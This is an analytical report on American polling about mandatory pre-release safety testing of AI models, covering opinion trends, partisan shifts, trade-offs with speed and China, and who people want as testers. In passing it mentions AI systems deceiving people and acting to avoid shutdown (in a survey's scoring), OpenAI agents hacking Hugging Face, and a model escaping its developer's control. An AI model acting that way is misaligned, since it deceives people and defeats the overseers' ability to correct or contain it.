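The average share of respondents who found an argument against testing convincing rose from 56% in 2024 to 63% in 2025. Respondents rated each argument regardless of whether they supported the proposal. The largest increase, from 49% to 59%, was for the argument that companies have their own reasons not to harm customers and that the market will solve the problem. The average for arguments in favour fell from 85% to 82%. The change of sample may explain part of this, but these results are not what one would expect if public support for regulation were rising steadily.

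The clearest change was in the gap between the parties. Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans in 2024 but three points less supportive in 2025. Under the proposal, the government or an independent body it has verified would do the testing, and the presidency passed from Biden to Trump between the two surveys. Republicans may have become more comfortable with government tests, and Democrats less so, because of who would be in charge. Large shifts within the parties can therefore cancel out and leave the national figure nearly flat.

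Most of the programs these surveys describe are also much narrower than frontier models, and the tests would look for bias, legal violations and weak data protection rather than whether a model could help someone make bioweapons. The surveys are good evidence that Americans have wanted pre-release tests for AI since at least early 2024, but people's views on loan software could stay the same while their views on frontier models changed.

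In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, 72% wanted independent experts to run AI safety tests. The two organisations ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers people's use of AI, their trust in it and their views on training, but reports no new result on testing, so there is no published 2026 figure for comparison.

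### Worry about AI

Surveys that repeated questions on wider attitudes back only part of the account these results suggest, which is that support for testing was high all along and worry about AI later rose to match it.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on annual surveys with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good. That is up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Expectations of job losses, however, reached a new high, with 79% saying AI will reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% in both 2023 and 2024.

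The change is much larger among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Among the whole population, that trust fell from 31% to 27%, which is still a little higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Over a longer period, optimism about AI has faded, while the share expecting more harm than good has barely changed. In 2015 and 2023, Monmouth asked whether AI would do more harm or more good to society, repeating a question from a 1987 survey by another company. The share expecting more harm was 39% in 1987, 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, but the share expecting more good fell from 20% to 11% and then 9%. The share who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015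 to 55% in 2023.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults that followed an earlier wave in late 2024. Between the two waves, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, even as the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. In 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The university's account gives no 2024 figure for that question, so it doesn't show whether support for strict regulation grew.

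Rutgers found the same kind of party reversal as the Maryland surveys did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence remained at 46%.

Even where worry about AI has increased, support for regulation may not have. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 46% of adults under 35 were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 61% of those 55 and over. Yet 76% of the under-35s favoured a federal agency for AI, compared with just under half of those 35 and over. When about four in five people already support a policy, many of those who become more worried will be existing supporters.

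### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

Several events in 2026 could have moved opinion on testing, including Anthropic's decision in April to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities and Trump's June order on voluntary access.

The best measurement across this period comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center surveyed a probability-based panel in February and March and again in June and July, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" was 65% in the first wave and 68% in the second.

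Most respondents took part in both waves, 1,241 people in all, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples. For an average or a percentage measured twice, the variance of the change is

Var(second − first) = Var(first) + Var(second) − 2 × Cov(first, second).

Treating the spring and summer waves as separate samples, Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers estimated a change of 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.2. When they followed only the people who answered both times, they estimated 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. The second interval is narrower because people who said "too little" in spring are likely to say it again in summer. That makes the covariance between the waves positive, which reduces the uncertainty, whereas separate samples have zero covariance. Both intervals include zero, the second only just, so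 a modest rise is quite possible but not established.

Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. If the spring's news about dangerous models had changed opinion on regulation as much, the survey would have detected it.

In January, the AI Policy Institute asked voters in the House districts a nearly identical version of its June question about a testing bill. Support went from 76% in January to 71% in June, and opposition from 10% to 13%. Because the two polls surveyed different populations, this is weak evidence that support fell, but it doesn't suggest a surge after Mythos.

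Between the same two surveys, support for limiting exports of AI technology to China, Russia and other adversaries rose from 50% to 64%, with the same wording. Support for giving CAISI, the government's testing office, a permanent basis in law rose from 49% to 64%, but the AI Policy Institute had rewritten that question to add that the office had recently reached agreements with major AI companies and that a future administration could abolish it. News about hacking may have made voters keener on security measures in particular, or voters nationwide may have been keener on them than voters in toss-up districts.

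The Maryland program also surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 House districts between late May and late June. Support for testing AI programs that make important decisions ranged from 71% to 85%, compared with 78% in the program's national survey in February. All of these surveys were conducted before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and before Trump and the AI companies signed their accord in September.

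## Support when testing is said to slow development or help China

Most of the questions described so far mentioned no drawback to testing. Opponents of strict rules, including President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, have argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Pollsters have three ways of asking trade-off questions, which present a drawback of this kind before people answer.

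With *an added clause*, such as "even if it slows down AI development", the pollster mentions a downside when asking people whether they support or oppose a policy. The result shows how many people support the policy after being reminded of the downside. To find out how much the clause reduced support, the pollster would also have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without it.

*A forced choice between goals* makes people pick one, such as careful development or staying ahead of China. The answers show which goal people put first when the two conflict, at least as the pollster has described them, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Someone who would accept a month's delay but not a year's still has to choose one goal.

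*A choice with a stated price* names an amount, such as a three-month delay, a higher subscription fee or a one-in-five chance that a Chinese company gets there first. If different respondents see different amounts, the pollster can trace how support changes as the cost rises. Suppose each person has a limit L, the longest delay they would accept in return for testing. Support at a stated delay t is then

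S(t) = the share of people with L ≥ t.

When pollsters ask about slower development without specifying the delay, they get a single figure for support, based on whatever delay each respondent imagined. Two people who would accept the same maximum delay may give opposite answers because one pictured a few weeks and the other five years. Nearly all the published questions about AI either mention the drawback in an added clause or force a choice, so they have this weakness.

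### Slower development

In spring 2025, Gallup and SCSP asked adults to choose between maintaining AI rules and developing AI faster. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents chose maintaining the rules.

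The word "maintain" may have increased support for the rules, because it implies that they already exist and that the alternative is to remove them. By then, there were hardly any federal rules on the safety of frontier models, since Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. The question also combined safety with data security, so people who cared only about the privacy of their data had a reason to choose the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

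Support was much lower on a similar question in the September 2025 Demand Progress poll, which also found 76% support for making companies prove their systems safe. Fifty-four percent of adults said it was more important to have more government oversight, even if AI progress was slower. Twenty-three percent preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. People are probably less willing to accept slower progress for more government oversight than for safety and data security.

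The drop from 76% to 54% within that poll does not isolate the effect of mentioning slower progress, because the policy also changed. At least 22% of adults wanted proof of safety but did not choose more oversight when it meant slower development. They may all have been unsure rather than in favor of speed, since the unsure group was large enough to include them.

The most recent national figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 24–27, 2026, just before Trump and the AI companies signed their accord. In it, 86% supported requiring AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI and 17% thought it somewhat important. Claims Journal reported that 81% put safety before the pursuit of innovation. The AI Policy Institute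 had also named slower innovation as a drawback in some of its June questions.

Most of these people, however, wanted slower development. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a survey taken at almost the same time, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Telling people who want slower development that safety standards might slow AI down gives them another reason to support the standards.

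Quinnipiac's published figures don't show whether people who would regret a slowdown in AI development would accept one for the sake of safety. The relevant respondents are the 23% who chose neither stopping nor slowing down, some of whom had no opinion. Since 86% of all respondents supported the standards, at least 9% must have supported them without wanting a slowdown. That is 39% of the smaller group, but the true share could be as high as 100%.

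Asking people to choose between safeguards and innovation partly avoids this problem, because most people like the sound of innovation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest, and 19% said promoting innovation. The share choosing the public interest was 83% among Democrats, 82% among independents and 77% among Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file, so the result does not depend on who joins online panels. But "the public interest" is hard to oppose, and it can include innovation.

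### Falling behind China

Pollsters have also asked about losing ground to China, which fewer people would welcome than slower AI development. The AI Policy Institute asked an early set of these questions in a poll of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country to get extremely powerful AI.

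The institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. It therefore presented both options as good for national security, so a respondent who feared China could have chosen the careful approach for that reason.

Another question in the 2024 poll mentioned testing directly. Half of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building very powerful AI, partly through "aggressive testing requirements" and other safety restrictions. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The remaining 27% chose neither. The question's premise was that the United States was ahead and that its testing requirements could somehow restrain other countries, so respondents could favor testing without accepting a Chinese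 lead.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 80% of registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the United States, and about 20% favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that majorities of every group chose caution. Men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were more likely to favour rapid advancement than women, Democrats and voters under 30.

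In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules, which might cede the country's lead to China, and keeping that lead. A majority chose the stricter rules. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow. Republicans were the least favourable, although more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, when the firm's question mentioned American companies becoming less competitive globally, a majority in every party supported stricter rules. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, or Republican opinion may have changed over the year.

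The age pattern also depends on which cost the question mentions. Voters under 30 were among the strongest supporters of caution in the December Fox poll, where the alternative was racing China. In the May poll, where the alternative was innovation, they were the age group least likely to put the public interest first, at 66% compared with 88% of voters aged 65 and over. This is probably because younger people care more about innovation than older people do, but less about beating China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 26% of adults under 30 consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

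### Wanting both safety and the lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the share varies widely between polls. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Quinnipiac found that 69% valued staying ahead of China. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, only 43% thought American leadership was extremely or very important.

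Much of this variation comes from which answers each pollster counted as important. Another 34% of Pew's respondents thought American leadership somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's figure. The AP-NORC survey also counted only "extremely" and "very" important, and slightly fewer than half of its respondents rated competing with China that highly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

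In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. But its two questions did not ask people to give up anything for the lead or compare it with any other goal.

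Many people must support limits on AI and also want the United States to stay ahead. If 80% of Gallup's respondents chose safety rules and 79% wanted the United States ahead, at least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) did both. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted to slow or stop AI development and 69% valued staying ahead of China, so at least about 46% held both views.

People can consistently want both safety tests and a lead over China in AI. Some may think that a few weeks of testing would not affect the race, or that a model that escapes its developer's control would be no use against China. Others may want both but care more about safety. It is harder to reconcile wanting to stop development altogether with wanting to stay ahead, unless China stops too.

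The opinion research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 to find out which messages about AI risk persuade people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and that most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is.

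Other people may doubt that the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were level and 33% were not sure. Few Americans seem to expect AI to help their country against China, either. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 how AI would affect US competition with China over the next ten years, 5% expected a positive effect, 43% expected a negative one and 30% were unsure. A negative effect could mean losing to China or a more dangerous rivalry with it.

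About eight in ten of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the results don't show which one they would choose if they could have only one.

A goal that fewer people rate as very important could still be the one more people would choose over the other. If 80 out of 100 people rate human control as very important and 48 rate competing with China as very important, all 48 could be among the 80 and still prefer competition when forced to choose. Then 48 people would choose competition and 32 would choose human control, while the other 20, who rated neither as very important, could choose either. Fox's forced-choice question makes this unlikely in practice, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out.

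The same caution applies to the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), which was funded by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. It also applies to Quinnipiac's figures, and the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal said it was unclear how respondents ranked competition with China against safety.

The ratings are more useful for comparing the parties. In AP-NORC's survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but Republicans were more likely to prioritise competing with other countries. Pew found a gap on the importance of American leadership, with Republicans at 54% and Democrats at 34%. An argument that testing would help China could therefore appeal to more Republicans than Democrats, while an argument about innovation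 in general would not divide the parties much.

### Experiments on cost and rivalry

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the length of a delay, the financial cost or the risk of losing to China in a question about testing AI models, though two experiments varied something related. Random variation is the best way to measure the effect of such a drawback, because the groups who see different versions are otherwise alike.

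In 2018, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. The researchers then asked all respondents whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked worsening the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

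GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that the article about staying ahead did little to change people's answers. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, and it made people less willing to invest in military AI. People's views on investment and cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). If people had treated the two as alternatives, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

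This is some evidence that the China argument is less persuasive to the public than politicians assume. But every respondent, including those who read no article, had already heard about the arms race, so the experiment compared arguments about the race and did not measure the effect of mentioning China in a question. It also took place years before ChatGPT was released, and military spending is a very different issue from safety testing.

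Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment from December 2025. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally.

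People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, which means that they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In many pairs, though, both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers assigned the aims independently and with equal odds, that happened in half the pairs, and a safety proposal in such a pair won 50% of the time by definition. The share x who chose safety when the aims differed must then satisfy

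0.56 = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × x,

which gives x = 0.62. The preference was stronger in Britain, Germany and the United States than in the other countries, so the American figure is probably somewhat higher.

Even so, 62% is well below the 80% in Fox's forced choices. The proposals also had other features, and someone who cared most about who was in charge might have picked an innovation proposal for that reason. Direct questions leave out such considerations, so they probably exaggerate how much safety would decide people's views of an actual bill. However, the experiment did not attach a specific loss to the safety proposals, so people could choose one without thinking that innovation would suffer much.

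One question specified a delay in months, but it asked about only one length. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, and about 60% of the public supported the call, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The pause was the purpose of the proposal, not a side effect of testing, so this support does not necessarily mean that people would wait six months for test results.

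A suitable experiment would not be expensive. A pollster could divide 2,000 people at random among four versions of a question on mandatory testing, which mentioned no delay, one month, three months or a year. With 500 people for each version, support near 80% and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.5/500) ≈ 0.061,

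or about six points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in support, though not a dip of three points. The results might not fall steadily with the length of the delay either. Some people who think AI is moving too fast might prefer a three-month delay to none.

### Whether support would survive a concrete cost

Support would probably fall in a debate over a real bill. "Slower AI development" is abstract, and most Americans welcome it anyway. Opponents would name losses that people mind more, most obviously in medicine. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). None of the trade-off questions above covered whether people would accept later treatments in return for safer models.

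Opponents would also cite competition with China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, reported that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI "can soften support" for restrictions on development. A plurality of its respondents saw a greater risk to American safety in the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than in rapid AI development at home.

People also tend to prefer a milder policy when they can choose one. In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters supported and 25% opposed a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. In a Quinnipiac poll later that month, only 30% of respondents chose to stop development when slowing it was also an option. The questions differed in other ways, but many people who would accept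 a pause evidently don't consider it the best option. Some supporters of mandatory testing might likewise prefer voluntary tests if a mandatory scheme looked expensive.

Testing should delay development much less than a pause would. The voluntary framework in Trump's June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and a draft the administration dropped would have allowed up to 90. Both are well short of the six-month pause that about 60% supported in 2023. A mandatory test might take longer, particularly if a model failed, but a bill's supporters could reasonably tell voters to expect a delay of weeks or months.

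People who stop favoring safety when a poll mentions a cost also don't seem to switch to favoring speed in large numbers. The table shows the questions with published figures for both sides. Figures are percentages, and a dash means almost everyone chose a side.

| Poll | What safety might cost | Safety | Speed or innovation | Neither | Safety, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, in TIME | A decisive advantage over China | 50 | 23 | 27 | 68 |
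| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80 | 9 | 11 | 90 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Slower progress | 54 | 23 | 23 | 70 |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Staying ahead of countries like China | 80 | 20 | – | 80 |
| Fox News, May 2026, in Balara | Less priority for innovation | 80 | 19 | 1 | 81 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86 | 9 | 5 | 91 |

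In each of these polls, between 50% and 86% of people took the safety side, and at most 23% chose speed or innovation or opposed the standards. The two lowest figures for safety come from the questions where the largest shares of people took neither side. Fox found nearly the same split whether the alternative to safety was racing China or promoting innovation, so the China argument does not stand out as especially damaging to support.

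The focus groups were also unimpressed by arguments for moving fast. Respondents disbelieved many of the claims in an Engagious script that promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. However, the firm was looking for messages in favour of safety rules, and it described this script's arguments as weak. A well-funded campaign against a testing bill would presumably use stronger arguments.

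A delay of a few weeks or months would therefore probably reduce support for testing from the 80s to perhaps the 50s or 60s, with many former supporters becoming unsure. Support would probably still exceed opposition. This estimate relies on questions about oversight, pauses and careful development, because none of the polls paired testing itself with a stated drawback. It also assumes that the loss of the American lead remains hypothetical. Opinion could move much further if a Chinese company released a clearly superior model while an American one was waiting for approval.

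## Who people want to do the testing

When pollsters ask whether the government, the companies or independent experts should run safety tests on AI models, Americans usually choose the experts. It is less clear what they expect of these experts, because pollsters almost never explain who would choose or pay them, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

### What makes a tester independent

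A tester's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, who sees its results and who can stop a release because of them. A firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. A developer that can choose among several firms can look for a lenient one. If only the developer sees the results, it can ignore them without anyone knowing. Even if others see them, the developer can still release the model unless someone has the power to stop it.

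*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and auditing firms. The public might get only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full version. Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the growth of auditing.

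People also want auditors to be free of political influence. A government office doesn't depend on developers for business, but it answers to politicians, so it may not be free of that influence.

Poll questions cover very little of this. Verasight came closest in June 2026, when it asked separately about review by outside evaluators, publication of test results and a federal power to block risky systems. Support for the three measures was 89%, 89% and 81%, so at least about 59% of adults must have backed all three (the sum minus 200). Verasight did not ask who should hire or pay the evaluators.

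### Experts, the government or the companies

The most direct comparison comes from a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP. Vigers and Lall report that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. The figures total 157%, so respondents must have been able to pick more than one tester.

The 24-point gap between experts and the government is therefore not the result of a contest between them. Let b be the share who picked both. Because 72 and 48 add up to 120, b is at least 20%, and it cannot be more than 48%. The share who picked one of the two but not the other is

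72 + 48 − 2b,

which could be anything from 24% to 80%. At one extreme, everyone who wanted government tests also wanted independent experts, and nobody chose the government instead of them. At the other, 52% wanted experts without the government and 28% wanted the government without experts.

A large minority of adults, at least 28.5% give or take rounding, picked more than one tester. The answers total 157%, and the smallest share of people who could have picked several testers comes from assuming that some picked all three and everyone else picked one. If x is the share who picked all three, then 3x + (100 − x) = 157, so x is 28.5%. Medicines are tested in a similar way, since the manufacturer runs the trials and the FDA reviews them.

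Gallup also asked who should write the rules for AI companies. Fifty-four percent said the government, 53% said the companies together, and 16% said each company for itself. So at least 21% of adults would let each company test its own systems but not write its own rules. Many people seem to think a company should test its own systems, provided it doesn't also decide what counts as passing.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems, found a smaller lead for experts. In its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 56% trusted independent subject-matter experts to make sure AI has proper guardrails, 50% trusted the companies developing it, 42% trusted federal agencies, and 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. Republicans trusted the companies (55%) about as much as the experts (56%), while Democrats trusted the experts more than the companies by nine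 points.

Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that experts and nonprofits came first again in Fathom's next survey, of 2,036 people in January and February 2026. But people who trust outside experts do not necessarily want launches to wait for them. On child safety, Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the public as split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with continued monitoring.

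In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 15% trusted AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). Fathom's 2025 survey, a few months earlier, put trust in the companies at 50%, but the difference doesn't mean that trust fell that far. Fathom counted everyone with "some" trust, and only 20% of its respondents trusted the companies "a lot". Fathom also asked about guardrails rather than about making decisions.

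Two other polls offered respondents different lists. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in September and October 2025 and asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed closely by national regulatory agencies, then independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. About half of adults favoured one of the two types of scientific organisation, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Whether and how to develop advanced AI is a much bigger decision than whether a model has passed a test, and someone might want scientists to do the testing but elected governments to decide whether to build the technology at all.

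Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also sorts respondents by how accurately they judged what AI can do. The 15% with the lowest scores put the technology companies first, while those with the highest scores preferred scientific organisations. The scores may reflect worry as well as knowledge, though, because respondents scored higher if they said that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

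Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because Fox split government into three options, which together drew 61%. Voters could not choose an independent body or a federal agency. Women and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry oversee itself, although women and voters under 30 were also among the most in favor of going slowly with AI. They may think companies should be responsible for making their own products safe, or doubt that Congress understands those products.

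The table shows these results alongside two from Verasight, which the next part explains. Figures are percentages, and a dash means the pollster did not offer the choice.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Who should test (several answers allowed) | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Trust to ensure guardrails | 56 | 42 (federal agencies) | 50 |
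| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 43 | 20 (federal) | 15 |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Who should oversee AI | – | 61 (states, Congress and president) | 28 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a dispute | – | 49 | 15 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom to trust in one case | – | 30 | 14 (Anthropic) |

Independent experts ranked first in all three polls that offered them as an option. The government ranked above the companies in every poll except Fathom's, though GovAI (2019) had also found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI.

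### When the government and a company disagree

In its June 2026 survey, Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent said the government, 15% said the companies and 35% were not sure. Democrats and Republicans chose the government at almost the same rate (53% and 52%). Adults under 30 were the least likely to be unsure, at 22%, while 58% chose the government and 19% chose the companies.

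Far more of the same respondents, 81%, had supported letting the government block a risky system, so at least 32% of adults supported this power without giving the government the final say in disputes. The risk was already established in the question about blocking, and some respondents may have imagined that an independent laboratory had found it.

Verasight then asked about a current dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent trusted the government more, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's write-up does not name the model, but the timing suggests the dispute was over the government's export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding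 AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the controls restricted access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 11 days after Verasight finished its survey.

Most people had no opinion, which is not surprising because only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude. Among those who took a side, 68% (30 out of 44) trusted the government more, compared with 77% (49 out of 64) on disputes in general. Republicans sided with the government by 38% to 9%.

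The case is weak evidence of who people want to do the testing, because the government was a party to the dispute and its remedy restricted who could use the models. Neither of Verasight's questions offered an independent examiner as an answer, even though 89% of its respondents wanted one to review powerful systems. Respondents who trusted neither side had to pick one or say they didn't know enough.

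### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had at least some confidence. Its polls have had similar results since 2023. Yet 65% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

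Those polls sampled different people, so they do not show how many hold both views. Anthropic measured both in a single sample. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least 51% therefore wanted government involvement but did not trust the federal government to make the decisions. Since 19% trusted state or local government, at least 32% (71 − 20 − 19) wanted government involvement but trusted no level of government to make the decisions.

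The two views can be consistent, because people may doubt that the government would do the job well but want it involved because only a government can force companies to act. Their low confidence may also come from the government's inaction, which would naturally lead them to ask for rules. Few people trust the AI companies, the obvious alternative. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

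Fathom's focus groups in August 2025 fit this explanation. One California Democrat said that legislators "aren't AI experts", and an Ohio independent called the federal government "very slow". An Ohio Republican wanted companies to build the systems and the government to set and enforce rules.

Such people might be satisfied if the government made testing compulsory and somebody with more expertise carried it out. Gallup's figures slightly support this, since 54% of adults wanted the government to write rules and 48% wanted it to run tests. But the difference is small, and nearly half of adults were content with government testers.

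Some of the distrust also depends on who is in office. In Fox's January poll, 57% of MAGA supporters and 55% of Republican men were confident that the federal government could regulate AI. A testing office that Republicans trust under Trump might lose their trust under a Democratic president, which is an argument for giving the office some independence from the White House.

### Government testers and private auditors

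Respondents distinguish "the government" from "independent experts". At least 24% of Gallup's respondents picked the experts but not the government, and Anthropic's respondents were more than twice as likely to trust experts as to trust the federal government. But there is no good evidence that they distinguish a government tester from a private auditing firm. No published poll seems to have asked Americans to choose between the two, although legislators who want outside testing will have to make that choice.

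"Independent experts" could mean university scientists, a nonprofit laboratory, a commercial firm or a government-appointed panel. Many people probably picture academics. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people would trust most for guidance on AI safety, AI researchers at universities were among the most popular answers. People might trust commercial auditors less.

Some pollsters have combined the government and outside bodies in a single question, so the answers don't show which one people prefer. RAND's 2025 survey also asked how important it was for "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" to oversee the most capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% rated this 6 or higher out of 10, including 48% who gave it a 10.

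The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, which is a different job from checking them. The choices included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership, but not a nonprofit organisation. "None of the above" was the most common answer. The researchers treat this answer as no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

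The University of Maryland surveys were similarly ambiguous, because the tester could be either the government or an independent body that the government had verified. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026) described tests by "government experts", a phrase that combines government, which many people distrust, with experts, whom they trust most.

### An auditor that the developer hires

The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September 2026 makes this ambiguity a practical problem, because each company is to hire its own external auditor. Suppose a developer hires a firm to test a new model, and the firm finds that the model gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. The developer disputes the finding and releases the model anyway. The auditor is a third party in the ordinary sense, but the developer chose it, paid it, received its report and decided on the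 release.

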